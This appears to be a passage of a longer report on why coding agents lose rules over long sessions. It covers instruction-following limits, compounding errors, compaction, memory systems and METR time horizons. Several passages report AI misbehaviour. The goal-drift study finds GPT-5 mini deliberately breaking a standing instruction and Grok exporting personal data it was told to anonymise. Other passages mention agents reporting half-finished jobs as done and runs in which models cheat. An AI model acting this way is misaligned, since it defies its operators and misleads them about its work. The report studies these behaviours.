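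The results differ so much partly because they involve different kinds of rules. A model can satisfy a rule to include the word "revenue" by using it once, but it has to obey a ban on the letter "e" in every word it writes. Vasileva found that as she added rules, compliance fell most for those that need tracking throughout the text. The rule about cents needs this tracking because it applies wherever the program handles money.

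The two tests also count success differently. Arize reports the share of words included, so a model that scores 99% on 5,000 words still leaves out 50. Vasileva counts a text as a success only if it obeys every rule, so small failure rates add up. If a model obeys each of thirty rules 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it obeys all thirty only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). At 99% per rule, the figure is 74%. Success rates fall this way even if no rule interferes with any other, so a failure on a long list of rules does not by itself show that the model was given more ideas than it can use at once.

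A real limit on capacity would make models follow each rule less reliably as the list grows, and Vasileva also found this. Averaged over all the models, the chance of following a rule was 72% when it was the only one. That chance fell by about 8% of its value with each added rule, reaching 41% with eight. The models followed all eight rules together 5.7% of the time. Raising the 41% average to the eighth power would predict less than 0.1%, so a few strong models probably account for most of the successes. Planning before writing did not help, and letting the models correct their work or try five times enabled them to follow only one or two more rules.

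Using another model to check the result can hide failures to follow instructions. *When Instructions Multiply*, by Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, tests models with up to ten instructions for text and up to six style instructions for code. According to Kutomanov's account, the success rate with ten instructions was 65.7% when a language model judged the results, but 21.3% when a program checked whether the instructions had been followed.

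Agents face longer and messier instructions than these. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents can follow instructions over long contexts. Under its strict grading, Claude Fable 5 did best, passing 36.2% of tasks, and no earlier model had passed more than 25%. Newer models have come out since, and an agent can fail such a task for reasons other than the number of instructions. Still, a model that can include thousands of listed words may not follow a company's handbook.

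### Human working memory

People can hold far less in mind than this. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that short-term memory holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan later reviewed many experiments and lowered the estimate to about four, ranging from three to five. Kutomanov recounts both findings and notes that Miller cared less about the number seven than about how people group items into larger units, which psychologists call chunks.

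Chunks depend on what a person already knows. The letters HTTPJSONHTML are twelve items to someone who has never built a website, but a web developer sees three familiar abbreviations. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could put back many more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Years of play had taught the master patterns that each covered several pieces, so the master could remember more of them without having a bigger working memory.

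Experienced programmers do the same with code. A beginner reads fifteen lines one by one, while an expert sees "try again three times, waiting longer each time" and has room for three more ideas of that size. An engineer who has worked on the shop for two years may hold "how we handle money" as a single chunk that includes the rule about cents. Models also recognise common patterns, but mostly ones learned from other people's code. Anything specific to this shop has to compete with everything else in the context window.

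Comparing a million tokens with four chunks is therefore misleading, because a token is often only part of a word, while a chunk can be an entire subsystem. The windows measure how much text a model can take in, while Cowan's number measures how many ideas a person can actively work with. Researchers have no agreed equivalent of Cowan's number for models. Kutomanov proposes using the number of simple word-replacement rules that a model can apply with 95% accuracy. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could apply 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Even with identical rules, the capacity depended on how often the model had to apply them.

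### The big picture or the details

*Current Limitations of LLMs*, an essay from July 2026, argues that a model can hold either the "big picture" or one of a dozen detailed views, but not all of them at once "like humans can".

This is partly a matter of space. At roughly ten tokens per line, a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines of code, which is enough for a small shop's design documents and all its code. Many commercial programs are much larger, and for those the claim is correct, because the agent has to choose which parts to load.

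When everything does fit, the evidence doesn't show that a model must choose strictly between overview and detail. Models lose accuracy as the relevant facts become more scattered and the chains of reasoning longer, from a point or two on ordinary documents to nearly all of it on a puzzle designed to be hard. A model can also fail to connect a general rule with a detail in a small task, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the longer warnings in Cognition's LOG_WARNING example.

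Contrary to the essay, an engineer can't hold a whole program and its details in mind either, because people have room for only about four chunks at once. Engineers switch between the overall design and the details. While thinking about the design, an engineer treats "payments" as one chunk and unpacks it when necessary. Agents can switch too, by opening a file or searching their notes. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information in an agent's context window from the much larger amount it can reach with its tools.

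Switching may be enough for much of programming. Belcak and colleagues kept the contexts of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol short, typically at 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, and report little or no loss of accuracy on a broad range of tasks, including fixing real bugs. But switching works only if something prompts the agent to look. The word "refund" may remind an engineer who knows the shop of the rule about cents. An agent without the rule in its window may never search for it, because nothing in the request for a refund feature suggests that the rule exists.

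## What happens to an agent during a long session?

An agent that would get the refund code right in the first hour of a session may get it wrong in the tenth. The simplest reason is that a longer session has more steps, and any of them can go wrong. The agent may also make new mistakes because of earlier ones, follow its instructions less closely, drift from its goal, or stall or stop early. Newer models have reduced some of these problems much more than others.

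### Compounding errors and repair

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, such as edits and commands, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and a single uncorrected error ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

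| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses this calculation to find how many steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to a given level. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right, the success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a short test, makes the feasible job ten times as long. Repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect, so recovery matters as much as accuracy.

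Real steps are less uniform than this. An agent that opens the wrong file loses a few seconds, while one wrong assumption about prices can spoil fifty later edits. The agent also has to notice an error before it can fix it, and rereading may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models that re-examined their own reasoning without outside information did not reliably improve it.

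Outside information can come from running the program. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch, which took about 1,000 model calls per game. Kimi K3 ran a median of about 160 checks per game, and GPT-6 Astra ran 55. Of Kimi K3's checks, 64% were type checks and isolated unit tests, which don't display the game. Nearly 90% of GPT-6 Astra's checks were either full builds with their tests or live checks in a browser, where broken controls show up. The two models scored almost the same on tests of the games' code, yet human players strongly preferred GPT-6 Astra's games. The models differ in other ways, so the choice of checks may explain only part of that preference.

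Errors can also carry over through the code, even when the agent has no memory of making them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests. Each request started a new conversation but built on the code left by earlier ones. The models completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests but only about half of the chains. That is still far more than if failures were independent, in which case a model that completed 84% of requests would complete only 3% of the chains. Failures probably cluster in certain chains, or later requests repair some of the damage.

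### Repeating earlier mistakes

The formula also assumes that reliability stays constant during a session. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant 99% reliability, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

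Accuracy on individual turns fell as the session went on. This could be due to the growing context or to the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose, so both context length and earlier mistakes contributed.

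Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. This probably happens because models learn to predict how a text continues, and a run of wrong answers tends to continue with another. In the online shop, an agent that has already mistakenly used decimal dollars in three functions might be more likely to do so in a fourth.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. When the history had no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

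Reasoning before answering removed the effect, at least on this task. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Presumably they recalculated the total from scratch using the words. Starting over is easy with a list of numbers but impractical with ten hours of edits.

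Telling a model to check its earlier answers worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 did 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six.

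Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. One agent, for example, kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. An agent might also repeat itself because it has no better approach to try.

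### Requirements that arrive over several turns

Programmers rarely state everything they want at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a puzzle about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asked how long he would need to get ready, then gave the numbers one message at a time. The study included more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python functions and database queries.

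When the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, they scored 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. When they received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations, so the problem isn't limited to long sessions.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Over ten runs of each conversation, the models' better runs were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their better and worse runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on it even after new information showed it was wrong.

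Unlike self-conditioning, this problem persisted in reasoning models. The two in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. It helped a little when the simulated user repeated all earlier requirements in every message. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 65, compared with 93 for the complete instruction.

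Later models have improved modestly. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had found a 33% loss in newer models, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also did worse when requirements arrived gradually, and the models that scored best on complete instructions did not always lose the least. Training can help a lot. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions given in pieces.

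In those experiments the user only filled in details of one request. Real users also ask for changes, and a change can break something that used to work. Programmers call this a regression. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn coding conversations on 542 tasks. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or to accept a wider range of inputs did the most damage. At least two of the models were small and old, so the upper end of that range probably overstates the problem for today's best agents.

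Old information in the conversation can also interfere with new information. In a test from *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a user revised a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated one. Its earlier replies still contained the old prices. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. Models can also fail to apply information that is still current. In another test, Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, but it recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them.

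### Goal drift

An agent's goal drifts when its actions gradually stop serving what the user asked for. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a standing instruction, which stayed in the context throughout, and then 12 coding requests in random order. In one project, the instruction was to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of verifying the user again before sensitive operations. The researchers also argued for the opposite in comments they planted in the code, writing some as friendly tips and others as stern official notices.

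GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request was breaking it in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it in this project, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of ten runs. In another project, where the instruction was to write passwords directly into the code, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke it more often as the session went on.

Forgetting doesn't explain these results. A second model read the transcripts and judged that GPT-5 mini was planning its violations. The drift was also mostly towards security and privacy, and the models usually followed the instruction when it favoured security and the comments favoured convenience. Grok was an exception, exporting personal data it had been told to anonymise in response to comments. Many engineers would also object to putting passwords in code, but they should tell their employer instead of quietly doing something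 else.

Saebo and colleagues used small projects and fairly small models, and their instructions were somewhat contrived. An ordinary project may contain old comments that contradict a new rule, but seldom an escalating series of comments arguing against it. Without the planted comments, the models broke the rules much less often, and some of those violations looked like simple mistakes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also reports that many agents drift under pressure from their context, and that one agent can pick up drift from another agent's context.

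Recent agents drift very little when nothing pushes them away from their task. Bai and colleagues divided the logs of their game builds into quarters, sampled actions from each, and had a language model judge whether each action still served the task. Builds typically lasted several hours, and the harness compacted the context several times. Over whole runs, the share of sampled actions judged to serve the task was 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest games, Kimi K3's worst quarter was the first. Most of its lapses broke rules about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan.

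Late in the largest builds, 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions followed its original plan, down from 100%. Nearly all the other actions still contributed to the game and were typically work that someone had approved after the agent wrote the plan.

These figures measure whether an agent is working on the right thing, not how well it does the work. The best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on the tests of the games' code. An agent in the online shop could spend ten hours on refunds without drifting and still make the mistake of storing the amounts in dollars.

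### Changes in manner

Long sessions also affect how models talk. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from volunteers, mostly software work. They copied the conversation at various points and added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might simply name Python. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

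They tried one of these sessions, with 1,242 user turns, on 23 models. For 17 of the models, the rating was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude had produced the session, so models from other companies were continuing a transcript they had not written.

The effect looks less certain across all 57 sessions. The main judge lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rating by an average of 0.165 points, but other judge models disagreed about whether it rose or fell. Newer models also differed widely in tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

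The change was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through the session, and then declined slightly. The 169 compactions made almost no difference, with an average change of 0.03 points. Text from an unrelated session produced a similar shift, so the cause seems to be agent work in general rather than the history of a particular project.

None of this shows that the code gets worse. The shift in manner came with some practical problems in ordinary chat. When asked for a single command and nothing else, four Anthropic models more often added other text after the long session, and several models from other companies wrote much longer answers. But when three models had to continue the coding task, the real history, which contained the file paths and error messages they needed, made their next tool call more accurate than the history of an unrelated task did.

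### Idling and stopping early

In a few experiments, agents have run for more than a day. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put coding agents in control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours and gave them no task. Thirteen of the agents used Claude Opus 4.7. They climbed hills, built towers and invented a form of bowling. But even with compaction, an agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of idling, so the researchers started a new session every hour and carried over the agent's notes.

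The agents also often signalled that they were done, so the software automatically asked them to continue. Sometimes an agent answered several of these requests in a row with only a full stop. One agent had just finished building a spiral galaxy out of blocks and wrote that it was resting on its edge.

The hourly restarts are often relevant to people who run agents for a long time, but they are weak evidence about programming. An agent with nothing to do can reasonably stop, while a coding agent with a list of failing tests has an obvious next step. Cloos and colleagues introduced the restarts to keep the experiment running, not to compare agents with and without them, and they expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents improve. Chen and colleagues describe a more worrying failure for programming, in which an agent reports a half-finished job as done. A count of idle hours would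 miss this failure because the agent may have been busy until it stopped.

### The newest models over several days

There is the least evidence about the newest models on the longest jobs. Sinha and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Saebo and colleagues tested small ones. Bai and colleagues used recent models, but their typical builds took only hours. The island agents ran for 30 hours, but they had no task and started a fresh session every hour. None of these experiments shows whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra makes more mistakes on the third day of a coding job than on the first.

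Researchers could test this directly by copying a session on its third day and giving the same new request to the copy and to a fresh agent with the same code. If the fresh agent did better, the long history would be the cause. If both did equally badly, the cause would be the model or the code produced in the first two days. Until someone runs this test, results from a few hours are a poor guide to several days because, as Chen and colleagues note, no one knows whether reliability over long tasks follows any general law.

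## Can notes, summaries and fresh starts replace memory?

A coding job that lasts for days can produce more text than any context window holds, so the harness has to remove some of it. Programmers and AI companies have several ways to save what an agent will need later. These methods can fail because the saved information never gets back into the window, or because it gets back but has no effect on the code.

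### How compaction loses a rule

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts the conversation into a summary when its context window is nearly full. According to Anthropic's documentation, it then reopens up to five files that it had read or edited, choosing those that changed most recently. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code supplies only its location. Compaction works the same way with a million-token window, but happens later.

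Suppose the programmer and the agent agreed on the rule about cents in conversation and never wrote it down. The rule could disappear like this:

1. In the first few hours, the agent builds the checkout and stores every price in cents.
2. In the sixth hour, the window fills up while the agent is working on the shop's search page. The summary covers the search bug and the next steps, and it describes the checkout only as finished and tested.
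3. The harness removes the old conversation and reopens five files, all of which belong to the search page.
4. In the tenth hour, the programmer asks for refunds. Nothing in the window mentions cents. The agent may open the checkout code and copy its pattern, or it may store decimal dollars.

A summary can also keep a rule but lose its exceptions. *Keeping Claude Code Refactors Consistent Across Long Sessions* (2025) gives the example of a rule to use a modern code style everywhere except in certain old functions. If the summary drops the exception, the agent may convert the old functions too.

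Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* traces such failures to irreversible decisions about what to keep, because it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Newer models seem to make these decisions better. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% with compaction on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. The newer models are also better at searching, so better summaries may explain only part of the rise.

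### A set-up that keeps the rule

The simplest remedy is to write the rule in a file that the harness always loads. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md from the project's main folder at the start of every session and rereads it from disk after each compaction. If the file contains the line "Store all money as whole cents", the rule is in the context window in the tenth hour of a session and in a new session the next morning.

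Programmers can attach a rule to particular files, so that it enters the context window only when the agent works with one of them. Compaction removes the rule until the agent next opens a matching file. A rule attached to the payments folder would be missing if the agent wrote the refund code in the orders folder without opening a payments file.

The agent may not follow the rule even when it is in the right file. Anthropic describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less reliably. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit. A hook could run a test that rejects prices with a decimal point, which would catch the mistake even if the rule were no longer in the agent's context.

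Claude Code also lets the model write notes for itself. The harness loads the first 200 lines of the notes' index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is shorter, into every session, and the agent opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. Anthropic used to encourage users to save such notes by hand, but its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says that the agent now does this automatically. Anthropic also removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It advises programmers to keep CLAUDE.md short and use most of it for a project's peculiarities, such as the rule about cents. According to a post on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, OpenAI similarly advises giving its own agent, Codex, a map of the project instead of a huge manual, and keeping plans and records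 of decisions alongside the code.

Notes need upkeep as they accumulate. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the notes. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses agents for legal work. The announcement does not describe the tests, and results from legal drafting may not apply to programming.

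### Handing work to a fresh agent

Another approach is to end the session deliberately and start a new one from written notes. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares agents to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. In Anthropic's first set-up, one agent broke the job into a list of tasks, then a coding agent implemented one feature at a time and left files for the next session. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer can build a basic version in an evening with a short script and a data file.

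Most projects also have notes in their version-control history, which records each saved change with a short message. A fresh agent can search this history to see when a line changed and, if the message gives the reason, why. A message such as "Store prices as cents to avoid rounding errors" would preserve a rule that "Update checkout" would leave out.

A fresh start also clears away old mistakes and irrelevant text, which compaction may carry over in the summary. Anthropic, however, originally used fresh starts because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its window, and compaction alone did not solve this. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and later called them "dead weight". They may still help in other settings, since Cloos and colleagues used hourly restarts to keep their island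 agents active with the later Opus 4.7.

An agent with a narrower job can also avoid filling its context window. An Anthropic engineer split the work of building an application among three agents that communicated through files. A planner wrote the specification, a generator wrote the code and an evaluator tested the running program. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one stage, they listed 27 criteria.

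The engineer gave this set-up and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a tool to make video games, using Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's tool looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three agents built a tool whose games worked, but building it cost more than 20 times as much. This is one comparison, judged by the person who designed the set-up, and the improvement may have come more from the evaluator's testing than from the written handovers. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages but kept the planner and the evaluator.

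Xiaomi's MiMo coding agent uses a separate agent to keep notes. According to kenhuangus, it fills in set fields, including the next action, design decisions and constraints. The constraints field should make the rule about cents less likely to be lost from the notes, though the agent still has to identify the rule as a constraint.

### Searching a complete log

An agent does not have to choose what to keep if the harness saves everything. PRO-LONG, Fox and colleagues' system, adds each action to a text file, along with the agent's brief plan and the result. The agent searches this file with ordinary commands or writes small programs to analyse it.

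Fox and colleagues tested the system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games whose rules players have to work out. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it, although the agent without the log could still write its own notes. Triggering compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000 lowered the score only for the agent without the log. Deleting the agent's other files after every call to the model lowered its score by half a point with the log and about four points without it.

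The log was of little use without good tools for searching it:

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Score with the log |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search for patterns in the text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log scored about the same as one with all the tools and no log. Some logs were more than 320,000 lines long, so reading them from start to finish was impractical.

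The log also helped across sessions. In NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, each agent played five games in a row, and the log carried over from one to the next. GPT-5.6's best score in the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The difference was small in the first game, when there was no earlier game to learn from.

These results may not transfer fully to programming. The log helped little in puzzles where the current board showed most of what the agent needed, and a codebase also shows much of its state. A log should help more with what the code doesn't show, such as why amounts are stored in cents or which approach failed last week. The agent also has to think to check the log, and a player working out hidden rules has more reason to review past moves than a coding agent asked to add a refund feature has to review past work.

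### Checking whether a record is still true

A coding agent's notes go out of date because the agent keeps changing the code they describe. Suppose a checkout test fails in the third hour and the agent fixes the problem in the fourth. An agent that searches the log in the tenth hour may find the failure but not the repair, and start fixing code that already works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that they focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

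Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, built a memory system that checks old records before using them. It works like this:

1. When the agent completes a useful piece of work, such as an edit, a test or a diagnosis, the system saves a permanent record of it. The record includes the state of the code at the time and the files, functions and tests involved.
2. One graph links records to each other. It shows, for example, that a repair depended on a diagnosis, or that a later edit replaced an earlier one.
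3. A second graph shows how the current files, functions and tests are connected.
4. When the window fills up, the system removes the full records but leaves short references to them.
5. After the context has been cleared, the system works out where the task stood and uses both graphs to find relevant records. It restores a record only if the code it relies on still matches and no later record has replaced it. Otherwise, the agent reads the current code or runs the test again.

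Xu and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, using one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in two harnesses. They compared it with the plain agent and with a simpler method that hides old tool output. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects. SWE-EVO has 46 usable tasks, which ask agents to take Python projects from one release to the next. SWE-Milestone has 98 stages of development in seven projects, and its score combines how much of the required functionality the agent added with how well it avoided breaking existing features.

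| Benchmark | Harness | Plain agent | Old output hidden | MemTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks solved | Codex CLI | 35.4% | 34.5% | 56.6% |
| DeepSWE, tasks solved | mini-swe-agent | 48.7% | 26.6% | 66.4% |
| SWE-EVO, tasks solved | Codex CLI | 47.8% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| SWE-EVO, tasks solved | mini-swe-agent | 52.2% | 23.9% | 63.0% |
| SWE-Milestone, score | Codex CLI | 28.6% | 24.4% | 46.4% |
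| SWE-Milestone, score | mini-swe-agent | 34.5% | 24.9% | 48.3% |

MemTrace did best in every row, but it did not make the agent reliable. On SWE-Milestone, the agent fully completed only 16.3% of the stages in one harness and 19.4% in the other.

The researchers also tested the system in Codex CLI with parts removed to see which ones mattered. On DeepSWE, saving and searching records alone gave 32.1%, slightly below the plain agent's 35.4%. Adding the graph of links between records raised the result to 44.2%, and adding the code graph as well raised it to 56.6%. Adding only the code graph gave 34.5%, so the two graphs worked much better together.

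On SWE-EVO, saved records alone raised the score from 47.8% to 65.2%, and the full system solved only two more tasks. But hiding old output, which adds no memory, also reached 65.2%, so much of the gain on that benchmark may have come from a less cluttered context window.

Outdated records were a common risk. Of 9,226 records that Xu and colleagues examined, 57% referred to at least one file that the agent later changed. A change to a file doesn't always make a record about it false, but someone or something has to check whether the record is still accurate.

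MemTrace increased the average running time of a SWE-EVO task from 30 minutes to 82 in Codex CLI but reduced it from 171 minutes to 114 in mini-swe-agent. All the tasks were separate, so the results do not show how well the system would carry knowledge from one job to the next over months.

### Eight months on one codebase

The best evidence about such long periods comes from a single project. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work with Claude Code on a simulation program that has grown to 633,446 lines. Helwig set the direction and approved the work, and the agent did nearly all the programming. In the last two months, one session ended and another began 90 times.

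Early in the project, the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed but that nothing was using, and it did so in three sessions in a row. Each time, the harness had put the relevant design documents in the context window, but the agent did not use them, so neither compaction nor a failed search can explain the mistake.

Helwig does not establish why the agent kept proposing systems that already existed. It may have missed the documents among other text, or mistaken a design for a plan that nobody had carried out yet. He changed the project's standing instructions to require the agent to check a list of existing systems before proposing a new one, and he made the harness add a "do not rebuild" warning when a request resembles something that exists. The repeated proposals stopped, but he cannot tell which change helped, because he made both at about the same time and the project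 was also changing in other ways.

This was one of four kinds of memory failure that he identified:

- **Knowledge loss:** compaction keeps the plan but drops the reasons behind it.
- **Repeated work:** the agent proposes something that already exists.
- **Context degradation:** the harness adds so many marginally relevant notes that people, and perhaps the agent, start to ignore them.
- **Silent memory death:** part of the memory system stops working, and everyone keeps trusting it.

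More notes might prevent repeated work, but they can also make every note easier to ignore. At one stage, a warning about outdated claims appeared on roughly four in five requests to build, investigate or decide something. Helwig then changed the harness to add notes only when a request shared enough unusual words with a saved record. Over ten days and 68 messages, it added notes three times in ordinary use. He judged all three relevant, but two were useless because they were attached to automatic messages that called for no decision.

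He also limited what went into the record. The system proposed saving 340 past decisions and dead ends, and only 106 passed review. The agent should use facts established in the current session without working them out again, but it must check claims in older documents against the code before acting on them.

To catch silent failures, the harness runs 11 checks on the memory system at the start of each session and logs every hook it runs. The log shows 85 failures in 78,933 runs, 84 of them in the first three weeks. On the first day, four hooks failed a total of 20 times because Windows could not handle some characters in the transcripts. Helwig also found that a backup for the search system could never have worked, because it produced lists of 768 numbers and the index required lists of 1,024.

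All this evidence comes from one project with no comparison group, and models improved during the eight months. Helwig built the memory system with the agent, which also runs it and helped write the paper. He has published a plan for a better test, in which a team turns off the warnings for 14 days and counts how often the agent starts to rebuild something that already exists. He also cites a contrary study of 391 sessions on another project, where accumulated rules and formal notes made the work worse and a minimal log fixed the problem.

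The three repeated proposals are still strong evidence that an agent can fail to use information in its context window, since one clear case is enough to show this. They do not show how often it happens or whether the newest models still do it.

### Engineers rely on notes too

Engineers, like agents, need notes. They use tickets, design documents and version-control history because nobody remembers a large program in full. Helwig cites older research on software teams, which found that teams lose knowledge when developers leave, documentation goes out of date unnoticed, and programmers interrupt their colleagues because so much knowledge is only in people's heads. He compares his agent to a developer who is replaced at every compaction.

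Agents have some advantages here. Claude Code loads the project's rules at the start of every session, which few engineers would do each morning, and an agent can search a log of 320,000 lines with a short program. But an engineer who has worked on a project for months remembers roughly what exists, so they are more likely to open the right document and take it seriously. A new employee might well have proposed Helwig's unused subsystem once, but probably not again the day after a colleague pointed out the existing code.

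## How large a job can an agent finish on its own?

Notes and fresh starts let an agent keep working after its context window fills up, but it can work for days and still fail at the job. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed measuring how large a job an agent can finish by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR chose to measure length because agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. People who call a model a drunk genius mean something similar, although a task can take a long time for reasons unrelated to memory.

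### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which works like this:

1. METR's staff assemble tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours count as two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
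3. Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has this formula:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is 0 and *P* is one half.

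If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and *b* is 0.6, we can find its 80% horizon by setting *P* to 0.8. This makes *x* equal to ln 4, or about 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 for the logarithm. Since 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 3.2 hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
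| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

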